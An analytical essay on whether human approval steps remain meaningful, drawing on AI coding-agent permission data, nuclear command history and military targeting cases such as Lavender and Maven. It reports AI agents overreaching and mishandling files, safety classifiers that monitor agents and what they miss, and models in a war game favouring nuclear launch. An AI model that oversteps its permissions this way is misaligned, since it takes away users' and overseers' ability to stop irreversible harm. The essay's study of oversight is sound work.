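People did considerably better in an experiment where bad requests were common. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) had participants supervise a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which overreached. Those who ruled on actions one at a time approved 96 of 238 overreaching requests, refusing about 60%. The tasks and the people differed from Anthropic's, so rarity may not explain the whole gap, but the difference is consistent with the search experiments. The result also shows that approval prompts can be useful.

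Many users let AI agents act without asking for approval. By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that automatically approved practically any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weak user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these the user had set the agent to approve everything automatically, and in 31 the request did not include enough information for the user to decide, with some reports involving both. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the prompt may not show what the script contains.

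In the terms used for nuclear safeguards, a user who approves without reading makes the step a formality, and one who writes a blanket approval rule disables it. Feaver's observation about military commanders also applies here, since a control that constantly interrupts people gives them a strong reason to bypass it. Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approval as a settled preference, because it may only reflect fatigue.

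### Is supervision disappearing or changing form?

A person can supervise an AI agent without approving every command. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time, and people with around 750 sessions did so more than 40% of the time. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns (the stretches of work between a user's instruction and the agent's stopping), compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic concluded that experienced users had changed their method, letting the agent work and stepping in when something went wrong.

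The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* interprets the same figures more sceptically, concluding that experienced users do not intervene much more often. Measuring interruptions per turn adds to the doubt, because a turn may contain many more actions when nobody has to approve each step. A higher rate per turn could therefore still mean fewer interruptions per action.

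People interrupt agents mainly to steer them. In Anthropic's data, the most common reason was to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). The developers Wu and colleagues surveyed most often stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task, and about a third named a risky or destructive command as a reason. These interruptions are real supervision and probably improve the work, but an interruption comes too late if the command has already deleted something that nobody can restore.

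The best sign that users' attention has moved to plans is that they reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes before starting work, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Users can understand plans and have opinions about them, and there are fewer to read. Many rejections may express a preference rather than catch a danger, but users who reject this many plans are evidently reading some of them. Reading a plan still won't reveal a harmful command that the agent chooses later.

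Wu and colleagues found no sign that developers who gave agents more freedom compensated with other protections. These developers tended to approve actions less carefully, without using more safeguards. Only 20% of respondents logged or audited what their agents did. Developers who reviewed code carefully were not reliably more careful about commands. Of those who closely reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review. These are volunteers' accounts of their own habits, but people have little reason to exaggerate their carelessness. So far, the evidence that supervision of the task has changed form is stronger than the evidence that anything has replaced the check on dangerous actions.

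### When is it reasonable not to look?

Sometimes the person should leave the machine alone. Kahn's example is F/A-18 fighters taking off from aircraft carriers. The flight computer sets the angle needed to clear the deck, and the Navy tells pilots to keep their hands off the stick during the catapult launch because manual correction makes a crash more likely. The pilots still monitor the launch closely. Their trust is well founded because the manoeuvre is narrow and familiar, and the Navy has good reason to believe that the computer flies it better than they would.

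Whether a reviewer should read an item they could reasonably skip depends on how likely an error is, how likely they are to catch it, and how much harm it would do. Suppose again that one item in 10,000 is wrong, and that two minutes of reading catches half the errors. Reviewers then spend 40,000 minutes, or about 83 eight-hour days, for each error they catch. That is far too long if the error would spoil a draft, but worthwhile if it would destroy a hospital's records. If they catch only 13.6% of errors, as Anthropic's testers did, the time rises to about 306 days. Half-hearted checking can take nearly as long as careful checking and catch far fewer errors.

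How closely a person needs to check an action depends most on whether it can be undone. Claude Code's automatic mode lets the agent edit files inside a project without review, because version control keeps earlier copies and the user can inspect the changes afterwards. Commands that could affect anything outside the project go to the classifier. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public API appeared to be irreversible, although Claude made the classifications and could not see everything that happened downstream. If the estimate is roughly right, users could approve many actions without reading them closely and still have time to study the few that cannot be undone.

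Well-founded trust, unlike inattention, should also vary with the stakes. The developers in Wu and colleagues' survey showed this pattern only partly. They were least likely to approve requests to read passwords and other secrets without close review, and most likely to do so for access to the internet and connected tools. But those who worked on safety-critical systems reported approving without close review more often than other developers for six of the seven kinds of action. Among developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents, 70% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how much people used agents. Some may have had good technical grounds for their confidence, as Petrov had for his doubts about the Soviet satellites, but the survey provides no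 evidence that people generally checked more carefully when the danger was greater.

Anthropic made the classifier the default for many of its customers in August 2026. On the company's own test of clearly dangerous commands, the classifier did much better than the people Anthropic had hired. But an earlier version missed 17% of a small set of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped, and the company still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. By then the user may not have read a command for hours, and has to start judging them in a session that has already gone wrong. This is very close to the job that Bainbridge thought automation left to people.

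Even reasonable trust creates a problem if other people mistake it for a check. A developer may be right to approve a harmless-looking command without reading it, but the log will record a human approval, and a colleague or an auditor may rely on it. The missiles at Minot were usually inert, and the handlers there relied on one another in this way.

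## What does "human in the loop" promise for nuclear weapons and military AI today?

Since 2022, the United States and several other nuclear powers have promised to keep people in control of nuclear weapons as their armed forces adopt AI. These governments are asking others to rely on human approvals that outsiders cannot inspect. Their promises sound similar but cover different steps between a warning and a launch, and they do not specify what the person in the loop must know or be able to do.

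### The wording of the commitments

The broadest American promise is in the Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022), in which the Biden administration committed to keeping a human "in the loop" for "all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions to begin or end nuclear use. The word "informing" extends the promise to the officers who assess a warning and the planners who prepare options. But the Pentagon decides which actions are critical, and an officer who only passed on a machine-written summary would arguably satisfy the wording.

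China accepted a narrower formula when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), the two leaders affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Chinese account, reprinted in Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima*, has almost the same sentence. Only the American account adds that the leaders stressed developing military AI prudently and responsibly. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Biden's national security adviser said the two countries had never made this statement before. The statement covers the decision but not the warnings and advice that lead to it, and neither account mentions a way to check compliance.

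The U.S. Congress protected a different stage, the one after the president decides. In section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal year 2025, *Sense of Congress with respect to use of artificial intelligence*, it declared that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the working of the weapons, the validation of messages from command authorities, and the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions. In the same section, Congress welcomed AI in early-warning networks and in planning, which make up much of what happens before the president decides.

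The UN General Assembly affirmed in a non-binding resolution in December 2024 that international law applies to military AI at every stage of a system's life. A year later it passed another non-binding resolution, which called for human control over nuclear command systems that use AI.

The Trump administration restated the American policy during a dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its AI model, Claude. A senior defence official told *The Washington Post* that a human remained in the loop "on all decisions on whether to employ nuclear weapons", and that no policy under consideration would give this decision to AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer also ran the story, as *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon's showdown with Anthropic* (2026). The official did not mention "informing" those decisions, which the 2022 review had also covered. This may not mark a change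 of policy, since the Pentagon also said that it would maintain the earlier pledge, and officials rarely state a whole doctrine when answering a reporter.

None of these nuclear promises covers the hypothetical attack in that dispute. According to a defence official, the Pentagon's technology chief asked whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down a missile heading for the United States, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that officials could call the company and work it out. Anthropic called this account "patently false" and said it had agreed to missile defence. Shooting down a missile doesn't require a decision to use a nuclear weapon, but it would use many of the same sensors that warn the president.

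### Bills, a memorandum and a British appeal

Congress may soon put a prohibition into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the defence bill for fiscal year 2027 on 10 June 2026. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the draft would forbid the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". It would not forbid AI in nuclear targeting, a ban Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill eight days earlier. Another Senate bill, S.4113, would bar the Pentagon from using AI "to execute the launch or detonation", according to the unofficial summary in Congress Docket's *A bill to provide for limitations on the use of artificial intelligence*. The difference in wording could matter, because a machine that chose when to launch and told a crew to fire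 would breach the committee's ban but perhaps not the one in S.4113.

For other weapons, the committee's draft requires more than a promise of a human in the loop. Operators would need ways to intervene or shut a system down, enough data to monitor it, and records of how it selected targets. The Pentagon would keep a database of failures and near misses. But the draft largely follows the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), a bill by Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons that would make it policy to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI as far as practicable while providing "continuous and rigorous human oversight". Expanding use and maintaining oversight will compete for the same people's attention. The Pentagon office that would have to test the systems also faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

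The House passed its own defence bill by 216 votes to 212 in July (Breaking Defense, *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate*, 2026). In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) was still comparing the House's bill with the Senate committee's draft. The nuclear prohibition was then a proposal that negotiators could still change.

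In a memorandum on AI in national security issued on 5 June, President Trump told the Pentagon to adopt advanced systems faster while keeping them controllable. He also gave it 90 days to update its directive on autonomous weapons so that AI respects the chain of command, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump says humans control the bomb. The code doesn't know that yet* (2026). The directive already requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase that the Arms Control Association says has never had a clear definition.

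The most recent appeal, and the broadest in subject, came on 30 November 2026, when the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails, which Burnham hopes to make part of an agreement during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. The one closest to a human-in-the-loop safeguard is that people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in. The announcement mentions neither nuclear weapons nor military use, and Burnham's main worry was AI that improves itself without human direction. An agreement along these lines could apply to military systems, but the announcement doesn't commit anyone to that.

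| Text | Warnings and options | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Carrying out the order | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US posture review, 2022 | Yes, where "critical" | Yes | Yes, where "critical" | Executive policy |
| Biden-Xi statement, 2024 | No | Yes | No | Political statement |
| Section 1638, fiscal 2025 | No, and it welcomes AI in both warning and planning | Not directly | Yes | Statement of policy in an act |
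| Pentagon official, February 2026 | Not mentioned | Yes | Not mentioned | Restatement of policy |
| Senate committee draft, June 2026 | No ban on targeting | Yes | Unclear | Draft as of mid-October |
| Burnham's call, November 2026 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Proposal for an agreement |

Some official assurances concern responsibility rather than control. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, said in 2023 that "there is always a human responsible for the use of force". But an organisation can hold people responsible for decisions they had no real chance to check, so her assurance does not establish that the responsible person could prevent a mistake.

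### What reaches the president

Even a president who decides alone relies on what others report. Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, argue that AI could raise the risk of an unintended launch even if every state kept its promise of human control over the final decision. A model might detect a threat that isn't there, and its reasoning might be too opaque for anyone to find the error in time. An enemy might tamper with it. Officers might trust it too much, as people often do with automated advice, or distrust it so much that they hesitate over a genuine warning. Saltini and Pan add that states cannot easily verify each other's promises.

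The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024), by Michael Klare and Xiaodon Liang, describes in more detail how disaster could happen. Nobody has real data on nuclear war, so developers would have to train a warning system largely on simulations. Such a system might learn patterns that occur only in the simulations. After training on thousands of simulated surprise attacks, it might mistake a conventional strike, or a single nuclear explosion that an enemy meant as a demonstration, for the start of an all-out attack.

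Military AI outside nuclear command could also lead to a nuclear crisis, and a promise to keep a human in the launch decision doesn't cover that risk. Nuclear and conventional forces share some communications and command systems, and the Pentagon wants to integrate them further. In a conventional war, planning software might recommend destroying an enemy command post that also controls nuclear missiles, if its developers gave too little weight to that second role. A human commander could approve the strike without realising that the enemy would see it as an attack on its nuclear forces. The enemy's leader would then have to decide whether to use nuclear weapons, even though both sides had kept a human in the loop. Klare and Liang also worry about drones that stray close to missile launchers, or hit one by accident, during a crisis.

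Secrecy makes it hard to know how much AI is already in nuclear command. Klare and Liang wrote in November 2024 that China, Russia and the United States were installing AI for data analysis and decision support in their nuclear systems. A month later, Saltini and Pan called integration "a distinct possibility". The two descriptions may differ mainly in what counts as AI or as part of the nuclear system.

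In a war game at King's College London, many leading language models quickly favoured launching nuclear weapons, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Paul Dean of the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative said that such advice could influence a human's decision to fire. That is plausible, but the result only shows how models play a game, not what a president would do with their advice or whether any government plans to ask a language model for it.

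### The case for letting AI help

Strategic Command sees AI as a way to give people better information sooner. Saltini and Pan cite General Anthony Cotton, its commander in 2024, as saying that AI could automate data collection and speed up both data processing and sharing with allies. Cotton also called for research into how errors might cascade and how AI might enter nuclear decisions indirectly. He and his critics agreed on many of the dangers, and differed more on whether the benefits justified going ahead before that research was complete.

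Automating the analysis of warning data could help. Software that compared radar tracks with a catalogue of orbiting debris might have identified the falling rocket body of October 1979 in seconds. Faster analysis of a missile's path might have shortened the scare over the Soviet exercise in March 1980. If a computer can do in ten seconds an analysis that takes an officer two minutes, the president has almost two more minutes to think.

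But faster assessment doesn't guarantee more time to deliberate. Commanders could use the time saved to wait for data from a second sensor, or they could plan to launch sooner. In the 1950s and 1960s, the armed forces used most improvements in speed to make weapons readier to fire.

The way software presents its answer also affects how well an officer can check it. If software merges satellite and radar data into a single estimate that an attack is 95% likely, the officer can still accept or reject the estimate but can no longer compare the two sources as officers did in 1979 and 1980. An AI system would strengthen that cross-check if it instead showed the officer where the satellites and radars disagreed.

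Klare and Liang suggest keeping early-warning systems separate from the systems that authorise nuclear use, with a person translating the output of one into the input of the other. That would stop an error from passing automatically between them, but it would do much less against an error the person found convincing.

### Could a number replace the promise?

Saltini and Pan propose that states agree on a limit to the risk of an accidental launch instead of relying on a rule about who makes the decision. They borrow the idea from civil nuclear power, where American regulators set a benchmark in 1986 that a reactor should have less than a one-in-a-million chance per year of a large radioactive release. For nuclear command, they suggest keeping the risk below one in ten million per year. Engineers would list the events that could start an accident, estimate how often each happens, and multiply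 each estimate by the chance that every later protection fails.

An example with invented figures shows what this adds to a promise. Suppose an AI system produces convincing but false attack data once in ten years. Automatic checks miss one in 100 of these errors, and officers miss one in 100 of those that reach them. False data then get past the officers about once in 100,000 years (0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001 per year). To meet the limit, the president would still have to reject 99 in 100 of the false warnings that got through. If officers grew used to a reliable system and began to miss half the errors that reached them, false data would get through about once in 2,000 years, or 50 times as often, even though every promise about human control was still being kept.

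The figures would have to allow for common-mode errors, since the same error could get past both the automatic checks and the people. They would also be very hard to estimate. Eight decades without an accidental nuclear launch are statistically compatible with a risk of almost 4% per year, which is hundreds of thousands of times the proposed limit. Saltini and Pan acknowledge that the techniques handle human and organisational failures poorly, and that states may be unable to quantify the risk with confidence. They think the attempt would still be worthwhile because it would show how little a promise of human control guarantees.

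Their conclusion that such promises may offer "little more than an illusion of safety" goes somewhat too far. A state that keeps the promise prevents a machine from launching on its own, which is worthwhile. The illusion comes from believing that the promise also protects against a person who launches because a machine was wrong.

### People who cannot keep up

Andrew Hill and Stephen Gerras, professors at the US Army War College, doubt that human control can survive fast conventional war. In *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory*, they compare commanders to two characters in an old television comedy who have to wrap chocolates on a conveyor belt. As the belt speeds up, the women fall behind and hide unwrapped chocolates in their mouths and clothes. Their supervisor finds no unwrapped chocolates and orders the belt to go faster.

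Hill and Gerras expect something similar once armed forces use masses of sensors and autonomous weapons. The machines will produce recommendations faster than people can judge them, and each delay will make the next recommendation more out of date. People will improvise because military culture discourages giving up and colleagues who might help will be just as overloaded.

They may bundle decisions, approving a package of strikes without looking at each target, or defer to the machine, approving its recommendations unread. They may also change its settings without permission so that it shows them less information, treats more decisions as routine, or handles more of them without their approval. In the terms used for nuclear safeguards, the first two habits turn approval into a formality, and the third quietly disables it. Hill and Gerras warn that such habits become routine because each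 one solves an urgent problem, and that the harm may build up unseen. They conclude that machines making lethal decisions without human intervention are "probably inevitable", and that speed and complexity must redefine the limits of human control.

They also suggest that a machine designed to be sensitive to human risk might make more compassionate choices than a person using a machine that only advises. They cite research in which people judged job applicants as less human after learning that an algorithm had selected them. But choosing an employee is very different from choosing a target. They also compare a well-designed machine with a poorly supported person, which is as much a reason to improve the advice as to remove the human.

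### Lavender and the 20 seconds

Hill and Gerras's main wartime evidence concerns Lavender, a system that Israel reportedly used to select people as bombing targets in Gaza. One user said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and did dozens a day, with "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". Another said he felt pressure because 36,000 more targets were always waiting.

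The quotations come from an investigation by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, published in *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* in April 2024 and based on interviews with six unnamed intelligence officers. By their account, the army approved wide use of Lavender's lists after a sample check found them about 90% accurate, and officers often used the 20 seconds only to confirm that the target was a man. That check could not detect when the system had wrongly marked a man as a militant.

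The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorist operatives. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently. This contradicts the officers' account of what the system did. It may not contradict their account of the human check, because the military described its rules and the officers described their practice, which can differ greatly from the rules. Six anonymous witnesses can't establish how common the practice was, but they had direct experience of the work and described their own conduct unfavourably.

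### A thousand targets and a school

A more recent case is the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, in which the American military used Maven, a targeting system from the software company Palantir. *Newsweek* reported in November, in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that Maven had helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. That is an average of one target every 86 seconds. But many people were working at once and could have prepared some of the strikes beforehand, so the average isn't a measure of how long anyone spent on each target.

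An American strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. Press reports citing US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings, and too much reliance on AI. Palantir said there was no evidence that its software was at fault, according to *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (*Outlook India*, September). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. In June, *The Next Web* quoted Amodei as saying that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

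These accounts are compatible. Software can work as its makers intended and still present an old record as current, and a person can make the final decision by approving that record. Out-of-date intelligence caused terrible mistakes before modern AI, as in 1999, when American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after officials used old maps and databases that did not show the embassy's new location. If the press accounts of Minab are right, the important question is whether the campaign moved too fast for anyone to check how old the information was or act on the warnings. Only the Pentagon's investigation is likely to answer that. Until it does, Minab is weak evidence about AI in particular, and better evidence that an assurance of a human final decision leaves out the most important facts.

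### Who sets the speed?

Hill and Gerras assume that people in these systems can't get more time to decide. Sometimes that is true. When dozens of missiles are attacking a ship, a weapon that fires without someone approving each shot may be the only one that works in time. But commanders often decide how many targets to strike in a day and how many people will check them.

The Lavender account illustrates the difference. An officer who approves 50 targets at 20 seconds each needs about 17 minutes. Spreading them over an eight-hour shift would give the officer almost ten minutes for each. The officers presumably had other work, and ten minutes might still be too little to establish who somebody is. But at 50 targets a day each, 25 people could clear even a backlog of 36,000 in about 30 working days. Unlike the time pressure of an incoming attack, the pressure to get through the list quickly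 came largely from the army that compiled it.

A force that slows down so that people can decide may lose moving targets, and an enemy that automates its own decisions may gain an advantage over it. A government's choice of tempo may therefore depend on its opponents' choices, much as Cold War alert rules did. This gives states a reason to negotiate limits and makes unilateral restraint harder, but it doesn't show that machines would choose targets well enough to operate without supervision.

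Hill and Gerras give good reasons to expect that human approval will become a formality under pressure. If it does, removing it may lose little protection, and would at least stop people from believing in a check that no longer exists. But a failing check can also be a reason to give people fewer decisions to review, add staff, or leave some weapons unused. The best remedy depends on how often the machine is wrong and how much harm its errors do. Hill and Gerras give no figures for either, which leaves a gap in their conclusion.

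Their argument fits nuclear use even less well. A president would face one enormous decision, perhaps with a few options, rather than a stream of small ones. Bundling would therefore hardly be a danger, though excessive deference to a machine's assessment would be. The time limit is also partly a matter of policy. The 2022 posture review stated that the United States does not rely on launching under attack, and that in the most plausible scenarios "there would be time for full deliberation". But it kept the option of launching under attack, which is the one situation in which a president might have only minutes to question what the machines reported.

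## How can an oversight step be kept meaningful?

Organisations do sometimes repair a human check that has become a formality. The nuclear record includes several repairs, and very different events prompted them.

| Safeguard | What led to the repair | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| American custody of weapons for NATO allies | A congressional inspection in late 1960 | Kennedy ordered locks for every weapon under NATO commands in 1962 |
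| Limits on advance orders to commanders | A new administration's review in January 1961, then a recommendation from Johnson's advisers in 1968 | Nothing in 1961; narrower orders in 1968 |
| Minuteman enable code | Strategic Air Command's plan to let one officer sleep on duty | Crews no longer held the code after 1977 |
| Strategic Air Command's response to warnings | False alarms in June 1980 | Duty officers usually had to check sensor data before alerting the bombers |
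| Payload checks at Minot | The discovery of live warheads at Barksdale in 2007 | Tighter storage and tracking, new leaders and a new command |

Strategic Air Command came closest to correcting itself in 1980, when false alarms put missiles on its screens that plainly did not exist, so nobody outside had to point out the problem. The other failures gave no such sign because they caused no trouble on an ordinary day. Allied aircraft stood on alert in Europe, missile crews sat beside their enable codes, and handlers at Minot towed missiles without checking inside them.

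A fresh look did not always help either. McGeorge Bundy's warning in January 1961 did not lead Kennedy to change the advance orders. The decline that led to Minot had also gone on for years. Davis (2019), in *What Do We Want from the Nuclear Command and Control System?*, writes that the command system "did not fare well after the Cold War", and that the dismissal of the Air Force's two leaders followed "embarrassing blunders". Davis is a former senior Pentagon official who supports modernising the nuclear forces.

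These cases suggest that people inside an organisation repair the failures they can see, while silent failures are fixed only through an outsider, an accident or a lucky change of plan. The cases can't show how often organisations correct themselves, because an officer who quietly revives a neglected check causes no scandal and probably leaves no memorandum for historians to find. Several of the remedies below try to make silent failures visible.

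### Recording the reason

The simplest way to keep people from forgetting why a step exists is to record the reason with the rule. A useful record would include the failure the step guards against, the assumptions behind it, and the changes that would make it unnecessary. For the payload check at Minot, it might have included the reason crews look through the window, which is that live and inert missiles are otherwise identical from outside. It would also have listed the assumptions that both kinds share the same shelters and that no instrument screens them on the way out. If the base began to store them separately or test each missile for radiation, someone should reconsider the check. A tow driver who was already sure about his missiles could have learned from such a record that the check was meant for drivers in his position.

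Operators of nuclear power stations keep design-basis records, which set out what each safety system has to do and in what conditions. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use and setting. Because the argument states its assumptions, an engineer who finds that one no longer holds can trace the conclusions that depended on it. A safety case for sole authority, written in 1948, would have had to assume that a president had days to think. Once missiles could arrive in half an hour, officials could hardly have missed that this assumption no longer held.

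Davis does something similar for nuclear command by listing Cold War requirements beside those he would set now. He warns that "vestigial mindsets and procedures" are probably more resistant to change than people recognise. He says launch under attack was the default in practice during the Cold War, despite what policymakers intended. It should not be the default now if, as he assumes, the United States could reasonably wait many hours before responding to a surprise nuclear attack. People who want silo missiles ready to launch would dispute that assumption, but because it is written down, they and Davis can argue about how long a response can wait instead of whether to keep a familiar procedure.

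Such records take time to write and maintain, and secrecy limits who can read them. They also can't contain what nobody knew, such as the impurity that made Fogbank work. Worst of all, people may write them without thinking about the danger. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. The Nimrod had a safety case, but it missed the danger that destroyed the aircraft. Charles Haddon-Cave led the official review and concluded in 2009 that the people preparing the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and that the work had become a paperwork exercise.

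People are more likely to read a record if they can't make a decision without it. Strategic Air Command had to explain what would replace the second waking officer before it could relax the two-person rule, and that requirement is why the enable codes were removed from the launch centres. An organisation could likewise require anyone who wants to drop or shorten a step to first state what will catch the failure once the step has changed.

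### Planting errors

Even when there is a record of what a check should catch, only a test can show whether the check catches it. At airports, software inserts fake images of weapons and bombs into the X-ray pictures of passengers' bags. Screeners don't know which threats are fake until they respond. Supervisors can then count misses, which they can't do with real threats because nobody knows about the ones that got through.

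Suppose a supervisor plants 60 errors and the reviewers catch all of them. If they really missed 5% of errors, the chance of catching all 60 would be 0.95 to the 60th power, or 4.6%, so the supervisor can be about 95% confident that the true miss rate is below 5%. When reviewers catch every planted error, dividing three by the number planted gives roughly the upper limit on their miss rate at that confidence level. Catching ten out of ten is compatible with a miss rate of up to 26%, while showing that reviewers miss fewer than 1% takes about 300 planted errors without a miss. One miss in 60 raises the upper limit from 5% to nearly 8%.

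The reviewer imagined earlier, who checks 50 items a day with one error in 10,000, would need about 2,000 working days to encounter ten real errors. If a supervisor plants one error a day, they will have 60 results in twelve weeks. Planting also makes errors about 200 times as common, which should help the reviewer catch them, because people find targets more reliably when targets are less rare. But the measured miss rate applies only while the planting continues. If an inspector tests reviewers for three months and leaves, the reviewers may become less alert and miss a larger share of errors than they did during the test.

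The calculation also assumes that planted errors resemble real ones. Reviewers may learn to recognise the fakes, and testers can only plant mistakes they have thought of. In 1983, the Soviet early-warning system mistook sunlight reflected from clouds for missile launches, an error that testers would probably not have thought to plant.

If managers use the results to rank people, reviewers have an incentive to raise their scores without reviewing more carefully. They may warn each other about planted items, much as missile officers at Malmstrom shared test answers. They may also reject anything slightly unusual, since a reviewer who rejects everything catches all 60 planted errors. Supervisors therefore also need to count how many good items reviewers reject. Reviewers would have less reason to cheat if managers used the results mainly to improve the work, for example by reducing the caseload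 when misses rise.

A planted error also has to be harmless if the reviewer lets it through. The test data at NORAD in 1979 and the drill in Hawaii both set off real alarms. The method therefore suits nuclear launch badly. Nobody would put a realistic but false launch order into the channel that carries real ones, and crews tested in a simulator know they are in one. Such a test can show whether they follow the procedure correctly, but not how they would respond if they thought the order was real.

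### Time, information and permission to refuse

Planted errors may show that reviewers miss a great deal, but not why. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes oversight as "an organisational design problem before it is an interface one", meaning that a better screen won't help much if the reviewer has too many cases or too little authority. It cites 1999 research by Skitka and colleagues in which flight crews followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves, and cross-checked less when the automation was present.

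Enough time for each review is the easiest condition to specify, because an organisation can divide the working day by the number of cases to see how long each one gets. The officers who reportedly spent 20 seconds on each target in Gaza could not have met any serious standard. But reviewers' time costs money, and a manager who bought an automated system to save labour will be reluctant to spend the savings on checking it.

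Extra time helps little if reviewers can consult only the machine's own account. The warning officers of 1979 could compare satellite data with radar data, whereas the deputy at Minot checked one flawed schedule against another. Where no second source exists, reviewers can at least form their own opinion first. A pathologist, for instance, could record a diagnosis before seeing the computer's. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) argues that systems should be designed to keep humans actively involved, and that hospitals must preserve pathologists' skill in examining tissue even as AI takes on more of the work.

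If pathologists did this for every case, the hospital would lose most of the time the computer saved. Doing it for a random tenth of cases would take far less time. The pathologists would keep some practice, and the hospital would learn how often they agree with the computer when they don't already know its answer.

Reviewers also need to be able to refuse without suffering for it. Major Hering lost his career for asking a question about refusal. Utah, which has several trials of AI in medicine under way, takes nearly the opposite approach when an AI system passes a case to a person. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, companies must treat such a handover as the tool working correctly, and the agreements ensure that companies gain nothing from fewer handovers. Patients can ask for a human without giving a reason, and in the refill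 trials pharmacists can send a doubtful prescription to a physician.

It is hard to tell whether people feel free to refuse a proposal. A year with no refusals could mean that every proposal was sound, that nobody was checking, or that everyone was afraid to refuse. Planting errors in some proposals can help separate the first explanation from the other two. Interviewing people who have refused, and tracking their later careers, may help distinguish inattention from fear.

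Protecting every refusal would weaken the "always" half of the always/never dilemma, so it matters where in the sequence the right to refuse lies. Davis would put it near the top. He proposes that a president who wants to use nuclear weapons first should need the consent of an independent authority, such as congressional leaders or the Secretary of Defense, unless Congress has already agreed to war. He also wants officials to be warned that a White House order may be unlawful if it comes without evidence of deliberation. The warning would give officers something specific to look for, which Hering never had. Davis concedes that the president could replace a defence secretary who refused.

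### Replacing the person with a barrier

Some checks require people to do something they do badly, and the better remedy may then be to stop relying on those checks. A coded lock on a weapon still works when people are bored or trust a colleague's whiteboard. Anthropic's classifier blocked far more dangerous commands than the people the company tested did. The acne-treatment system from Nolla Health, one of the companies in Utah's trials, can choose only from approved treatments applied to the skin, so no physician has to watch for a dangerous pill. It must block or refer cases involving minors, pregnant patients or severe acne.

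A barrier stops only what its designers anticipated, and it can be disabled as quietly as any other safeguard. Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, noted that a lock adds nothing if the combination travels with the weapon. Software barriers can also be hard to verify. Davis thinks nuclear command increasingly relies on systems too complex for anyone ever to verify fully. A short list of permitted drugs is fairly easy to verify, but a second AI that judges the first is much harder to verify and may miss the same errors.

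Barriers therefore also need testing. In a separate Utah trial, software from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, outside testers who tried to misuse the system found potential vulnerabilities. The office still judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

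### Taking down a fence

Adding checks and barriers without removing any eventually produces the clutter that construction crews complain about, and each useless step takes attention from a useful one. In 1929 the English writer G. K. Chesterton described a reformer who wants to remove a fence across a road because he sees no use for it. A wiser reformer tells him to leave it until he can explain why somebody put it there, when he may be allowed to remove it.

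Chesterton's rule is to find out why a step exists before removing it. The rule would have helped when the Air Force stopped requiring crews to sign for bomber weapons by serial number. Signing made each crew look at the weapon, and the Air Force's reported reason for dropping the signatures didn't address that. But knowing the original reason for a step doesn't settle whether to keep it, because the reason may no longer apply or a better protection may have replaced the step.

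The rule that a step should stay until someone knows why it was added works badly when nobody can find out. Applied strictly, it would keep a step forever because its author retired without leaving notes. If an honest search fails to find the reason, an organisation could suspend the step for a limited period, as long as any harm would be small or reversible and someone measured the results. The step would return on a fixed date unless someone made the case for dropping it. A trial like this makes sense for one of three meetings about the same heat hazard, but not for a safeguard against accidental launch, where a year without an accident would prove almost nothing.

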